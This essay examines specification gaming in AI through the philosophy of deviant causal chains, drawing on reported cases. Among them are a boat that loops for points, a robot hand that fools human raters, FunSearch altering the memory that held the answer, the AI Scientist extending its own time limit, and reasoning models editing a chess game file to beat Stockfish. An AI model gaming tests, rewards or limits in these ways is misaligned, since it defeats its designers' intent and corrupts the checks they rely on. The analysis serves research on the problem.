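# Specification gaming as departure from the designer's intent, not the agent's

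## Specification gaming and deviant causal chains: the two ideas

Specification gaming is AI researchers' term for behaviour that scores well on a task without doing what the people who set the task wanted. In the standard example, a team at OpenAI trained a program in 2016 to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people take the point of the game to be finishing fast and ahead of the other boats. But the game awards no points directly for progress round the course. Players earn points by hitting targets along the route. In *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei write that the team had assumed the score would reflect finishing the race.

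The program found an isolated lagoon where it turned in a large circle and kept knocking over the same three targets, timing its movement to arrive just as they reappeared. It caught fire repeatedly, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track. Its score still averaged 20 per cent above that of human players, and was higher than any boat could earn by completing the course normally.

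*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a post for the AI company DeepMind, defines specification gaming as "behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome", a definition that papers still cite. The specification is whatever the designer wrote down or built as the measure of success, such as a scoring rule, a set of software tests or an instruction in English. An exploit is a particular unintended route to a good score. The DeepMind group had collected around 60 examples by then. In one, the designers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and they rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over, which raised the bottom face without stacking the blocks.

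The boat example is ten years old, but this behaviour still occurs. According to *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026), language models that have learned to write code this way sometimes overwrite the tests that should check their work, or end a program early, and so pass without a correct solution. Many researchers call this "reward hacking", but usage varies. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) treats specification gaming as the general failure and uses "reward hacking" where the system exploits the reward signal or the evaluation machinery. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) distinguishes exploits that a model learns in training from those it produces in use. The choice of label does not affect the question of whose intention the behaviour departs from.

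### How a score becomes behaviour

The boat and the robot arm both learned by reinforcement, a form of trial and error. At each step the program observes its situation and acts, and the environment returns a number, the reward. The program's policy is the rule that chooses its next action in each situation, such as steering left when the water looks a certain way. In modern systems the policy is usually a neural network, in effect a very large formula with adjustable numbers. Training changes those numbers to make actions that led to high reward more likely next time.

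OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening of the company's online introduction to the subject, states the aim as a small piece of mathematics. Training looks for the policy π with the highest expected return, where in the simplest version the return is just the sum of the rewards in one run:

J(π) = E[r₀ + r₁ + … + r_T]

Here r₀ is the reward at the first step, r_T is the reward at the last, and E is an average over the possible runs. For the boat, each r is the number of points it scores at that step. The sum has no separate term for crossing the finishing line. If circling in the lagoon collects more points than racing, circling is the better policy by this measure, and a training procedure that arrives at it has worked correctly.

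Krakovna and colleagues draw that conclusion for specification gaming in general. They put the blame on a misspecified task and not on any flaw in the learning algorithm, and they add that someone who only wants to know whether an algorithm is any good should take gaming as a good sign. It becomes a problem for the person who wanted the blocks stacked. (They file the boat under badly designed "reward shaping", the practice of paying small rewards on the way to a goal. In OpenAI's own telling nobody at the company designed the points; the team took over the score that came with the game. On either account the points made circling the best policy.)

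What the designer wants, what the designer specifies and what the system does are three different things. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) illustrates the difference with a robot that moves a mug. The designer wants the mug at the other end of the table within a reasonable time, without damage to the mug or anything near it. The designer's intent therefore covers how the robot moves the mug as well as where the mug ends up. The specification might be a formula that penalises slowness and rewards keeping a distance from other objects, but it will leave out some of what the designer wants. The system's behaviour is what the robot actually does with the mug.

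Rudner and Toner's last level is observed behaviour. This differs from a learned objective, which is the goal, if there is one, that best explains what a trained system does. We cannot tell from the film of the boat in the lagoon whether its goal is to score points, to knock over targets, or whether it has anything that deserves to be called a goal. It might not have one, since a reward can shape a policy during training without becoming the thing the policy aims at.

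### Acting for a reason, "in the right way"

Philosophers of action use the word "deviant" in their own sense, which grew out of the question of what separates the things a person does intentionally from the things that merely happen to her. According to the causal theory of action, behaviour is intentional when the agent's own reasons or intentions cause it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Action* calls this possibly the most widely accepted theory on the subject, and traces its modern form to the American philosopher Donald Davidson. In his early version, a reason consists of a desire for something and a belief that acting in a certain way will bring it about.

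*Essays on Actions and Events* (Davidson, 2001), a collection of Davidson's earlier papers, uses an example to show why a theory of intentional action must include causation. A cook wants a tastier stew and believes that sage would improve it, and sage goes into the stew. But it may have gone in because someone knocked the cook's hand, in which case the desire and belief fit what happened but didn't cause it. The theory can count the action as intentional only if the cook added the sage *because* of that desire and belief.

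"Because" covers too many cases. In "Freedom to Act" (1973), Davidson imagines a climber holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would rid him of both. The thought so unnerves him that his hands loosen. He has a desire and a belief that would make sense of letting go, they cause his hands to open, and he gets what he wanted. By the simple causal theory, he has dropped the man intentionally, yet he never chose to let go. This is why Davidson says that reasons must cause an action "in the right way".

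Davidson did not think anyone could say what the right way is. He argues that it doesn't help to add a link, so that the desire and the belief must first make the climber want to loosen his grip, because the same problem arises at each step: how did the first want produce the second, and how did the second open his hands? Replacing desires with intentions doesn't help either. Keil, in *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?*, points out that one can easily rewrite the story so that the climber forms the intention to let go right now, and only then loses control of his hands.

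The same paper by Davidson contains a second case, which he credits to Daniel Bennett. A man shoots at someone he means to kill and misses widely, but the noise stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the intended victim to death. The gunman wanted this death, and his shot caused it. Another philosopher, David Armstrong, had proposed that the chain of events must roughly match the agent's reasoning. This chain does not, because the gunman's plan was to kill the man with the bullet and did not involve pigs. Davidson was unsure whether a condition like Armstrong's could handle odd chains in the outside world, and he thought the problem insurmountable in cases like the climber's, where the oddity lies between the mind and the movement. Davidson expressed only doubt that the gunman's killing was intentional, whereas most later writers say that it was not.

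Both stories involve a deviant causal chain, in which an intention or desire causes the result the agent wanted, but by a route that stops the agent from having brought it about intentionally. The two kinds of deviance are usually distinguished by where they occur relative to a basic action, which is something a person does without doing anything else in order to do it, such as crooking a finger. Basic deviance breaks the link between the agent's mind and the basic action, so the climber did nothing intentionally. Nonbasic deviance leaves that link intact and breaks a later one, between the basic action and its effects, so the gunman shot intentionally but did not kill intentionally.

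Whether the deviation happens inside or outside the agent's body doesn't determine which of the two kinds a case belongs to. Keil reports a variant by Ralf Stoecker in which a clumsy man injects himself with a useless drug to cure his nausea, hurts himself so badly with the needle that he vomits, and feels better. Everything that goes astray happens inside his body, but the case is still of the same kind as the example with the pigs, because he performed the injection on purpose and only its effects took a strange course.

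### The boat beside the climber

Davidson's climber wants to be rid of the man on his rope, and the thought unnerves him so much that his hands slip, so he gets his wish by accident. The boat in the racing game stays in control as it steers toward its points. Its case also differs from the one in which a gunman misses his victim but the shot stampedes wild pigs that trample him. When the boat hits a target, the game adds points as it always does.

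Some proposed solutions to the problem of deviance sharpen the contrast between the climber and the boat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that none has won general agreement, but several appeal to guidance or sensitivity. Harry Frankfurt argued that a movement is an action because the agent guides it while it is happening, whatever came before. Others ask whether the movement would have changed if the circumstances had. The climber's hands would have opened in the same way on a stickier rope, or if he had learned that a safety latch held the rope to his hips. The boat's circling seems different, because its timing matches the reappearance of the targets. OpenAI reports no trial in which anyone moved the targets or changed their rhythm, so the match is evidence of control but does not prove it. Still, the boat is very unlikely to have kept hitting three targets at the right moment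 by luck. The fires and collisions are mishaps, but the boat's points come from hitting the targets.

People and animals game specifications too, and with people it seems obvious that the departure is from the designer's intent, not the agent's. Krakovna and colleagues mention a student who copies a classmate's homework to get the answers right. The student gets his marks just as he planned, not by a fluke, while the teacher's plan fails. Rudner and Toner describe a captive dolphin in Mississippi whose handlers gave it fish for bringing them litter. It hid litter in a corner of its pool and tore off small pieces, trading each one for a fish.

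This suggests that specification gaming in general departs from the designer's intent, not the agent's. On this view, the boat shows a designer-level departure, because what it did was not what OpenAI's team wanted, but no agent-level deviance, because what it did matched its own objective. This would also explain why exploits look so competent, since the system is succeeding at its own objective.

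The claim that specification gaming departs from the designer's intent but not the agent's assumes that the system has an objective and that somebody knows what it is. The student example makes these assumptions easy to overlook, because the student has a plan and could be made to admit it. If the boat has no objective, then the claim that its circling doesn't deviate from its objective is only trivially true. If its objective is something other than points, the high score doesn't prove that the boat achieved it.

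The word "deviant" makes all this harder to see because it doesn't specify what is being deviated from. As Keil remarks, nature has no right or wrong ways of bringing things about, so the standard has to come from somebody's plan or expectation. Writers on AI and writers on action tend to take it from different people. When *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* speaks of a model's "unintended behaviors", the relevant intention is that of whoever set the task, whereas when a philosopher says that the climber let go unintentionally, it is the climber's. The word "agent" is also ambiguous. In reinforcement learning it covers any program that picks actions, while in the causal theory it means someone with beliefs and desires to act on.

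Christoph Lumer, whom Keil cites, calls "deviant causal chain" a misnomer because sometimes no link in the chain is deviant and the agent achieves his aim through a false assumption, such as mistaking one person for another. Still, the intended result occurs in all of the philosophers' cases, whereas OpenAI's team intended the boat to finish the race and it did not.

Confusing the two ideas matters in practice because "deviant", in the philosophers' sense, implies an agent who has lost control. Yashin (2025), in *Causal Deviance in Brain–Computer Interfaces (BCIs)*, describes basic deviance as a case in which the mental state leads to the intended outcome, but by accident and without the agent being in control. Someone who thought of the boat this way would look for a fault in its steering and try to make it a better player. Krakovna and colleagues warn that this can backfire, since a very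 good algorithm may find an intricate exploit that a poorer one would have missed. With more control, the climber would have held on or let go on purpose, but the boat would probably have stayed in the lagoon and scored higher.

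## What the behaviour departs from, and whose plan that is

Anyone who calls an outcome deviant is comparing it with something, and it isn't obvious what. Keil complains that philosophers have mostly skipped this question and gone straight to repairing the causal theory of action, adding one condition after another to exclude cases like the climber whose nerves loosen his grip. He thinks the repair is hopeless, but that we can still say what these cases deviate from. His answer also applies to designers and the systems they train.

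The standard can't come from nature, which has no right or wrong routes. Keil compares deviant causal chains to the side effects of a medicine. The leaflet distinguishes these from the main effect only because people want the main effect and not the side effects, a difference no chemist could find by studying the drug.

Alvin Goldman thought that neurophysiologists would have to describe the characteristic way in which wants and beliefs produce an action, and that nobody should demand this of a philosopher. Keil replies that somebody must sort the cases into intentional and unintentional ones before a physiologist can look for a bodily feature that the unintentional ones share, and there may not be one. In the case of the pigs, a physiologist would have nothing to find, since the gunman's brain, nerves and trigger finger all worked perfectly.

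In CoastRunners, circling and racing are both sequences of steering commands that earn points. An engineer could record every number in the boat's network and read every line of the game's code without finding anything that marks circling as a fault and racing as correct.

### Three ways for a plan to meet the unforeseen

Suppose that someone acts on a plan and something unforeseen interferes. Keil distinguishes three outcomes:

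- The aim fails. The gunman misses and his victim walks away.
- The agent adapts. A driver meets a closed road, finds another way and still catches her flight.
- The result comes about anyway, but not in the way the agent planned or foresaw, and without any adjustment on his part.

Only the last of these is a deviant causal chain. In that case the agent becomes what Keil calls "nature's handyman", someone who sets off a process that happens to produce the result he wanted.

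A deviant causal chain is therefore a kind of success, despite its name, because the planned result does occur. If it doesn't, the plan has failed, however strange the events along the way.

Whether an agent has achieved the intended result can depend on how specifically the agent described it. Keil considers an objection in which the gunman had resolved to kill his victim with a well-aimed shot to the head, and had noticed the pigs but dismissed the danger that they would bolt. According to the objection, the stampede then conflicts with a definite part of his plan. Keil agrees, and says this is why the case is no longer a deviant chain. The gunman wanted a death by shooting and didn't get one. So the same stampede is a deviant success if he aimed to kill the victim, and a failure if he aimed to shoot him in the head. People who discuss specification gaming also switch between loose and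 specific descriptions of the designer's aim, often without noticing.

Keil doubts that anyone has an intention so loose that nothing would count as deviating from it. Someone with this "stoic" intention, as he calls it, would aim to bring about a result and accept any incident at all that helped. A person can't have intended a route that he could not foresee, and if he says "so be it" afterwards, he is only covering up the fact that he did not intend what happened.

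A scoring rule, however, comes close to what Keil thinks no person has. CoastRunners adds points when a boat hits a target, whether the boat is racing, circling or on fire. If the score is the only standard, no route to a high score can be deviant, but that is because of the scoring rule, not because of anything about the boat.

### Blanks in the plan

The obvious answer to Keil's question is that deviant chains deviate from the agent's plan. Jerome Shaffer proposed something like this in reply to Roderick Chisholm's story of a man who wants to kill his uncle, drives recklessly, and runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle. Shaffer argued that to bring about an end intentionally, a person must also intentionally bring about any means he needs to reach it, which the driver did not do.

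Keil finds this too simple. Almost nothing we do goes exactly as we pictured it, so if every mismatch counted, almost every action would be deviant. And often nothing in the plan conflicts with the strange event. The gunman in the original example never noticed the pigs, so he had no intention to avoid them.

Keil borrows an idea from literary theory to explain this. If Flaubert doesn't tell us whether Emma Bovary has a mole on her right shoulder, there is no fact of the matter, whereas a real woman either has one or hasn't. Plans likewise leave most details blank, and the world fills in all of them. Most of the ways it can do so are harmless, but a few are not, as in the example with the pigs.

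Krakovna and colleagues found the same gaps in the specifications of AI tasks. In one of their examples, a simulated robot was meant to learn to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, because its designer had made wrong assumptions about the simulator's physics. They write that designers seldom make such assumptions explicitly, and that more likely the details never occurred to them. They also imagine a road traffic management system whose designers assume that the routing software has no security holes, so nobody would think to tell the system not to exploit them.

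Keil's own answer is that a deviant chain departs from the course of events that would have matched the agent's intention as the agent spells it out *afterwards*. Before he fires, the gunman can rely only on a vague expectation that things will go normally. Once he has seen the pigs, he can say something definite: "I didn't mean to do it like that." Keil insists that this is the old intention made more specific, not a new one. The gunman would be lying if he now claimed that he had never wanted the man dead.

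Keil argues that an agent cannot disown an outcome just because he regrets it in hindsight. The gunman's state of mind before he fired already determined what he would have said about the pigs if a being who knew the future had told him about them. His later verdict is sincere only if it matches that answer.

To decide which departures are large enough to matter, Keil adopts a test from Christoph Lumer: whether the agent would have changed his plan if he had known about the complication. Carl Ginet describes a footballer who shoots at goal. The goalkeeper touches the ball, which alters its path slightly, and it goes in. The footballer would have taken the same shot if he had known about the touch, so he scored intentionally.

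The test works less well for the pigs. A gunman who cared only that the man died might have fired anyway if he had known that a miss would bring out the herd. By Lumer's test he would then have killed intentionally, even though he didn't know the pigs were there. Designers are easier to judge because their reactions usually leave a trace. After an exploit they either keep the system as it is or change something, and the change is good evidence, though not proof, of what they would have done had they known.

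Other philosophers look for the standard outside the agent's plan. Jakob Roloff adds to Davidson's theory the condition that an event is an action only if its causes worked in the way that has typically produced such actions in the selection history. Yashin favours reliability theories such as Joshua Shepherd's, which requires the path from intention to result to give similar results in similar circumstances. Both ideas were developed for agents with intentions, so they apply only loosely to trained systems. But training is a kind of selection, and an exploit that survives it is what the process selected. The boat also hit its targets repeatedly. On either view, the circling would probably not be deviant for the boat.

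But we can't use either view to establish that the circling departed from what OpenAI intended, because a history of selection and a record of reliability contain no information about what the team hoped to see. We need the team's intention, including the gaps where it left things unspecified, and a way to fill those gaps, which Keil's account provides.

### Whose list is the system following?

In *Intention* (1957), the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe describes a man who goes round town with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the detective writes "butter" when the man has bought margarine, the mistake is in the detective's record. But if the man's own list says butter and he buys margarine, the mistake is in what he did, and it would be absurd for him to correct it by changing "butter" to "margarine" on the list. This is true whether he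 wrote the list himself, as an expression of his intention, or his wife gave it to him as an order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret Anscombe* quotes the passage in full.

Anscombe's story has only one shopping list, but specification gaming has two, because what the designers want differs from what they write down. Suppose the wife wants butter but writes "something to put on toast", and her husband buys margarine. He has made no mistake according to the list. By Anscombe's rule the mistake is still in a performance, but it is in the wife's, since she set out to write down what she wanted and wrote something else.

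This fits Krakovna and colleagues' diagnosis that a faulty specification led a robot arm to flip a Lego block instead of stacking it. They say a fuller specification would have required the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. The designers wanted the block the right way up all along, but this is the kind of intention that people specify only after a robot has turned a block over.

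The gaming system's behaviour certainly agrees with the written list and disagrees with the unwritten one. But "following" a list suggests more than agreeing with it. The husband can read his list and check it again in the shop. Comparing the boat's behaviour with the score can't show whether anything inside its finished network functions as a list.

A score can also serve as a record of what happened, as when an evaluator marks an attempt as a success, and that record may be false. The boat's score was accurate, since the boat did hit all those targets, but hitting targets was the wrong thing to ask for.

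In other cases the record is false. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) retells a 2017 experiment in which researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp objects. From time to time a person watched two short video clips of the hand and chose the one that came closer to the goal, and the system worked out a reward from these choices. But the person saw the scene from only one angle, and the hand learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it seemed to be grasping it. People who preferred those clips were keeping a false record, and the researchers treated it as one. They added visual cues to help evaluators judge depth and left the goal unchanged.

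Some AI systems have made corrections like the absurd one in Anscombe's story, where the shopper alters the list. FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system, looks for new mathematics by having a language model write programs, which an automatic evaluator scores. Alex Novikov, one of its developers, told Dharna and colleagues that in one case the system found the part of the computer's memory that held the correct answer and changed the contents to make the answer easier to match. The AI Scientist, a system that runs machine-learning experiments and writes them up, once overran its two-hour limit and edited the code to extend the limit to four hours instead of making its experiment faster.

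### Failures and deviant successes

*AI Finds A Way* catalogues 26 such stories, 16 of them previously unpublished, drawn from the work of more than 100 researchers. Dharna and colleagues sort cases of reward hacking by whether the flaw lay in the reward, which favoured the wrong behaviour, or in the environment, which left open a way round the task. They admit that the boundary is fuzzy, and they place one story according to how the researchers fixed the problem. Keil's three outcomes suggest a different way to sort the cases, by whether the designers got the result they wanted.

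OpenAI's team did not, so the boat is a plain failure and not a deviant causal chain, even from the team's point of view.

The robot hand is harder to classify. If the researchers wanted a person to rate the clip as a grasp, they achieved that by a route they hadn't foreseen, and the hand is a deviant success. If they wanted the hand to hold the object, they failed. Software tests raise the same problem. A programmer might ask for a function that sorts lists and supply ten tests. The function she gets back passes them all by recognising the ten inputs and returning stored answers, but it can't sort any other list. This is a deviant success as an attempt to pass the tests, but a failure as an attempt to sort lists.

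People form intentions about the measure as well as the task, usually as a means to something else. A team may plan for weeks to raise a benchmark score, for example. One could object that nobody wants tests to pass for their own sake, so the real aim is always the task and every exploit of this kind is a failure. That seems right as a verdict on the finished product, but the same people can aim at both the task and the measure at the same time, so any classification has to state which aim it is using.

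The table does this for five cases from the catalogue. The last column compares the behaviour with the reward, since nobody established what objective, if any, these systems had learned.

| Case | Designers' aim | What happened | Failure or deviant success | Agent's side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boat in CoastRunners | Finish the race ahead of the other boats | It circled in a lagoon and hit the same three targets | Failure | Each hit earned points in the usual way |
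| Simulated robot hand | Grasp an object | It hovered between the camera and the object | Failure at grasping; deviant success at getting a good rating | The ratings shaped the reward, and it got good ratings |
| Teams in StarCraft II | Learned controllers win small battles | The units left the controllers' zone and the game's built-in AI took over the fighting | Failure at learned control; deviant success at winning | Reward rose, but another program did the fighting |
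| Explorer in NetHack | Reach a character called the Oracle, deep in a dungeon | It stayed on the first level and hallucinated until a monster looked like the Oracle | Failure at reaching the Oracle; deviant success at passing the check | Reward came through a partly random process that it could set off repeatedly |
| Controller for a fusion reactor | Keep the plasma stable | It kept the plasma stable with coils that served another purpose, which strained the machine | Deviant success | It achieved what the reward measured |

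In the StarCraft experiment, several learning programs each controlled one soldier in a small battle. The researchers saw the rewards rising and thought training was going to plan. Jakob Foerster, who was on the team, recalls that when they looked at the behaviour, they found the soldiers were running out of the area where the learning programs had control. Outside that area, the game's own AI, a fairly good player, took over. The team changed the boundary to prevent this. Dharna and colleagues therefore file the story under badly constrained environments, and remark that it would have belonged under badly designed rewards if the team had added a penalty instead.

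NetHack is a dungeon game from 1987. In the version of the task that Martin Klissarov and his colleagues used, the agent had to reach the Oracle, who lives somewhere between the fourth and ninth levels. Earlier methods had often failed, but their agent registered success 40 per cent of the time. The researchers had every reason to be pleased with this result until they watched the runs and found that the agent had stayed on the first level, where it hunted and ate a monster called a yellow mould. Eating it causes hallucinations, during which every monster on the screen changes its appearance at random at each step. Often a monster next to the agent eventually took the form of the Oracle, and the software that checked for success wrongly recorded one.

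The fusion reactor is the clearest deviant success of the five, because we don't need to redescribe the aim as a rating or a test. A tokamak holds hot plasma in place with magnetic coils. Researchers trained a neural network to control the coils of one in Switzerland. They worked with plasma physicists there who had spent years perfecting their own controllers. The network kept the plasma stable for two seconds, which the physicists had thought impossible. But it did so partly with coils meant for something else, which put a lot of mechanical strain on the machine. The physicists asked the team not to do it again. The team removed the network's control of those coils and retrained it successfully.

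By Lumer's test this was deviant, because the physicists would have excluded those coils had they known, and they did exclude them once they found out. But the case is very different from that of the pigs, because the network that stabilised the plasma was the one the team had built for the purpose, and it worked through magnetic fields, as planned. One could fairly say that the team stabilised the plasma intentionally and that the strain was a side effect, like those on Keil's medicine leaflet. The two readings disagree about whether the success was intentional, but on both, the problem was that nobody had given the network information the physicists had.

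Whether a success is deviant also depends on whose plan we compare it with. Martin Riedmiller, who led the work on the learning side, called this kind of exploitation "really cool". He wanted to know whether a neural network could do what had taken engineers years, and it could. The physicists had a machine to look after, so the same two seconds of stable plasma that fulfilled Riedmiller's plan were a deviant success under theirs.

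All these designers act first, by building and training something, and the deviance comes later. Designer-level deviance therefore resembles the case of the pigs, not the case of the climber. Yashin classifies some machine-mediated actions the same way. If a person gives a mental command to a brain–computer interface and the computer then malfunctions, she has still acted, and the deviance affects only what follows from her action.

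Some unforeseen solutions are welcome. In 2014 the physicist Mario Krenn wrote a program to design experiments with entangled photons (particles of light whose properties are linked). He gave it two crystals, each able to produce a pair of photons with three possible linked states, and assumed that it could reach at most 3 × 3 = 9 dimensions of entanglement. A week later it had found an arrangement with ten. Krenn and his supervisor, Anton Zeilinger, needed days of discussion to understand how it worked. In the program's design, all the photons came from one crystal or all from the other, with the two possibilities in superposition, so the choice of crystal added a further possibility to the count. The method resembled a famous experiment from the early 1990s that Krenn had not known about.

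This looks like Keil's third outcome, because Krenn got what he was looking for in a way he had not foreseen. But he had no wish to object that he hadn't meant it like that. Lumer's test needs a small change to cover his case, since Krenn would not have needed a search if he had known about the arrangement in advance. It is better to ask whether the designer would have closed the route off, as the physicists in Switzerland did and Krenn would not have.

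Krakovna and colleagues place unexpected solutions on a spectrum that runs from the flipped Lego block to Move 37, with which AlphaGo astonished experts in its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol. They say there is no objective way to tell desirable and undesirable solutions apart. If this means that nothing in the machinery separates them, Keil would agree. But in his view there can still be a fact about what the designers would have said if asked beforehand, and for the Lego block and Move 37 their answer is not hard to guess.

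### A chess prompt with a blank in it

The intent behind an instruction is much harder to guess when the experimenter who gave it did not really want what she asked for. For *Demonstrating Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2025), Alexander Bondarenko and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety group, gave language models access to a computer's command line, encouraged them to look around, and told them to win at chess against Stockfish, a far stronger program. Some models, including OpenAI's o1-preview and o3, edited the file that stored the game to give themselves a winning position. Others, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, never did so under the standard instructions.

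The study led to headlines about AI that cheats, and to a long online argument over whether it had shown that. Critics pointed out that the instructions never ruled the behaviour out. The researchers had given the models access to the files and left them unsecured. They had not mentioned a tournament or said they were measuring chess skill. Editing a game file is often innocent, as when a programmer wants to see how Stockfish handles a lost position. One critic imagined a man locked in a room whose door will open only if he beats a chess engine. Nobody would call him a cheat for editing the game file to get out.

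The study's defenders, including one of its authors, replied that chess has well-known rules and that the models know them. Most of the models left the file alone, which suggests that the instructions did not naturally read as an invitation to edit it. And o3 still edited the file when the researchers removed the encouragement to look around. The critic agreed that everybody knows the rules of chess, but answered that the models had to work out whether they were facing a game of chess or a puzzle with a chessboard in it, which the rules don't settle.

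Keil's account helps with part of this dispute. The models can't be cleared just because the prompt did not rule the behaviour out, since the gunman's intention did not rule out the pigs either. Every deviant chain depends on something that somebody's plan left open, and if the plan had covered that point, the result would have been a plain failure. To show that the models did what the user wanted, the critics need the stronger claim that the user, if asked beforehand about editing the file, would have said it was fine. The examples of the programmer and the locked room are best understood as arguments for that claim.

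The models are supposed to have departed from the intention of an imaginary user who wants to win at chess. Palisade's researchers had no interest in beating Stockfish. They ran the experiment to find out whether models would do this sort of thing, and they expected that some would, so for them the route was not a blank. Their aim was to observe what the models did, and that went more or less to plan. The defenders imagine a user who wants a proper game, the critics imagine one who has set a puzzle, and nobody can put Lumer's question to either user.

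One participant proposed describing the set-up to ten random people, without using the word "cheating", and asking them whether the model had cheated. Their answers would at least show how most people interpret what the request leaves unstated. Most people who ask for a win at chess probably mean a win by the rules, so they would consider an edited file a failure. The encouragement to look around makes this less certain, so the runs without it are better evidence.

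The critics' second argument concerned what the study could show about the models. Suppose you wave an arm at some fallen branches and ask landscapers to clear up the mess. If they also demolish a freshly painted gazebo, you would start to wonder about them. But if they take away a sculpture you had made out of sticks and left without a label, you learn only that you give poor instructions. Both are real departures from what you intended, but only the demolished gazebo is evidence about the landscapers.

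A defender objected that nobody had held earlier examples to this standard. Researchers call the boat's circling specification gaming without suggesting that the boat was malicious or ought to have known better. This is a fair defence of the label, which requires only that the behaviour satisfied the specification and missed the intended outcome. It doesn't show that the models are untrustworthy. Bondarenko and colleagues encouraged that conclusion when they explained why cheating at chess matters by saying that we want AI systems to be trustworthy and not to cheat people. To justify it from an edited game file, they would need to know what the models took the task to be.

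## From reward to learned objective

We can't tell how a model understood its chess task from the edited game file, or what goal the boat had, if any, from its high score.

The designer writes a specification to express an intent, training on that specification produces a policy, and the policy produces behaviour. Specification gaming starts with a mismatch between the intent and the specification, and we can quantify both. If the policy has an objective, it forms later, during training, which is much harder to inspect.

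### A boat game in 100 steps

Consider a simplified version of CoastRunners in which a run lasts at most 100 steps. Crossing the finish line earns 50 points and ends the run. A boat can also circle in a lagoon off the course, hitting a 10-point target once every 10 steps. Suppose for now that the lagoon is too far from the finish line for a boat to reach both in one run.

A boat that races gets 50 points, and a boat that loops gets 10 × 10 = 100. The designer wants the boat to finish, so by the designer's measure racing is worth 1 and looping is worth 0. The ranking under the specification is therefore the reverse of the designer's.

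Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turned this kind of reversal into a definition. Two reward functions, R₁ and R₂, are "hackable" if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Here J₁(π) is the average total reward that policy π would collect under R₁, and J₂(π) is the same quantity under R₂. In the general version, later rewards can count for less than earlier ones, but the toy game counts them all equally. In that game, R₁ is the designer's measure, R₂ is the points, π is looping and π′ is racing. Looping scores lower than racing on the designer's measure (0 < 1) but higher on points (100 > 50), so the two reward functions are hackable.

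Whether a pair of reward functions is hackable depends on the environment. If runs lasted only 40 steps, looping would earn 40 points, and racing would still earn 50 if the boat could finish in time. Ranking these two policies by points would then match the designer's preference.

It also depends on which policies are available. Suppose the boat can get from the lagoon to the finishing line in 30 steps. It can then loop for 70 steps and finish just in time, earning 70 + 50 = 120 points, more than from only racing or only looping. A designer who asked only for a finish would get one, but if he would have forbidden the detour, that finish would be a deviant success in Keil's sense. The two reward functions still count as hackable because pure looping is still possible, even though a well-trained boat would no longer do it. So hackability means only that improving a policy by one measure could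 make it worse by the other. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is conservative.

Laidlaw and colleagues give a narrower definition, quoted in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), that is closer to what a designer worries about. The written measure is hackable if the policy that scores best on it does worse on the true measure than a reference policy, which for the boat might be ordinary human play. The definition applies only where the two measures are correlated under the reference policy. By this standard, the boat game is hackable when the boat has to choose between scoring in the lagoon and crossing the finish line, but not when it can do both.

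Hackable pairs of reward functions are hard to avoid. Skalse and colleagues imagine a robot whose owner wants three rooms cleaned and values them equally. If the owner rewards it only for the attic and the bedroom, no plan that scores better is worse for the owner. But if the owner rewards it only for the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, which the owner would prefer. They also prove that if policies may choose actions at random, with any probabilities, every pair of reward functions is hackable unless the two rank all policies in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same score.

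We can work all this out without knowing anything about the boat. The definition compares two ways of scoring policies and doesn't include what a looping boat is trying to achieve. Swapping R₁ and R₂ leaves the pair just as hackable, so the definition captures the departure from the designer's intent only once we say which measure is the designer's.

### What reward does to a policy

Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that we can't conclude the boat wants points just because training pushed it towards them, and that the word "reward" misleads people into drawing this conclusion. In the kind of training he discusses, a reward strengthens whatever computations in the network led to it, but doesn't automatically create any interest in reward.

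Turner gives the example of an AI whose trainer presses a button whenever the AI puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that recognise rubbish and pick it up. If the AI later works out what the button does, Turner sees no reason why it should seize the button, because training strengthened decisions about rubbish.

Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not produce a reward-seeker, since evolution selected for reproductive fitness without producing animals that aim at it. Reward in training also always accompanies some other outcome. If an AI gets a reward exactly when it bins some rubbish, then selecting for reward selects equally strongly for binned rubbish. In the lagoon, every point came with a target hit, so selecting for points could not have favoured a boat that aimed for points over one that aimed for targets.

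Turner limits his argument to methods that adjust a policy directly and don't have it plan with a model of the world. He thinks some people care about reward for its own sake, and he doesn't rule out machines that do too. He also says he had not analysed reinforcement learning that starts from a language model. That gap has become important because a language model has already been trained on text about rewards and graders, so it may have thoughts about reward for reinforcement learning to strengthen. A later forum post, *When is reward ever the optimization target*, reports that the writer Gwern disagrees with Turner more broadly and holds that reward is the target for a wide range of algorithms.

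So Turner has shown that we can't infer that the boat was pursuing points just because it was trained with them, but he hasn't ruled that out.

### Three readings of the loop

The looping boat's behavior has at least three possible explanations. The boat may be pursuing points and hitting the targets to get them. It may be pursuing the targets themselves. Or it may have no goal and just repeat the movements that training reinforced.

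An experimenter could tell them apart by freezing the boat's network, so that it stops learning, and then changing the game. The targets would move to the far side of the lagoon and no longer earn points. New red buoys outside the lagoon would be worth 10 points each, and the screen would show this in the same way it showed the targets' value during training.

| What the boat is after | What it does in the changed game | Whether the original loop was deviant for the boat |
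|---|---|---|
| Points | It leaves the lagoon for the buoys | No: it got the points it was after, in the usual way |
| Targets | It follows the targets, although they now pay nothing | No, but its success lay in hitting targets, and the high score was a by-product |
| Nothing | It circles in the empty water where the targets used to be | The question doesn't arise, because it had no objective to depart from |

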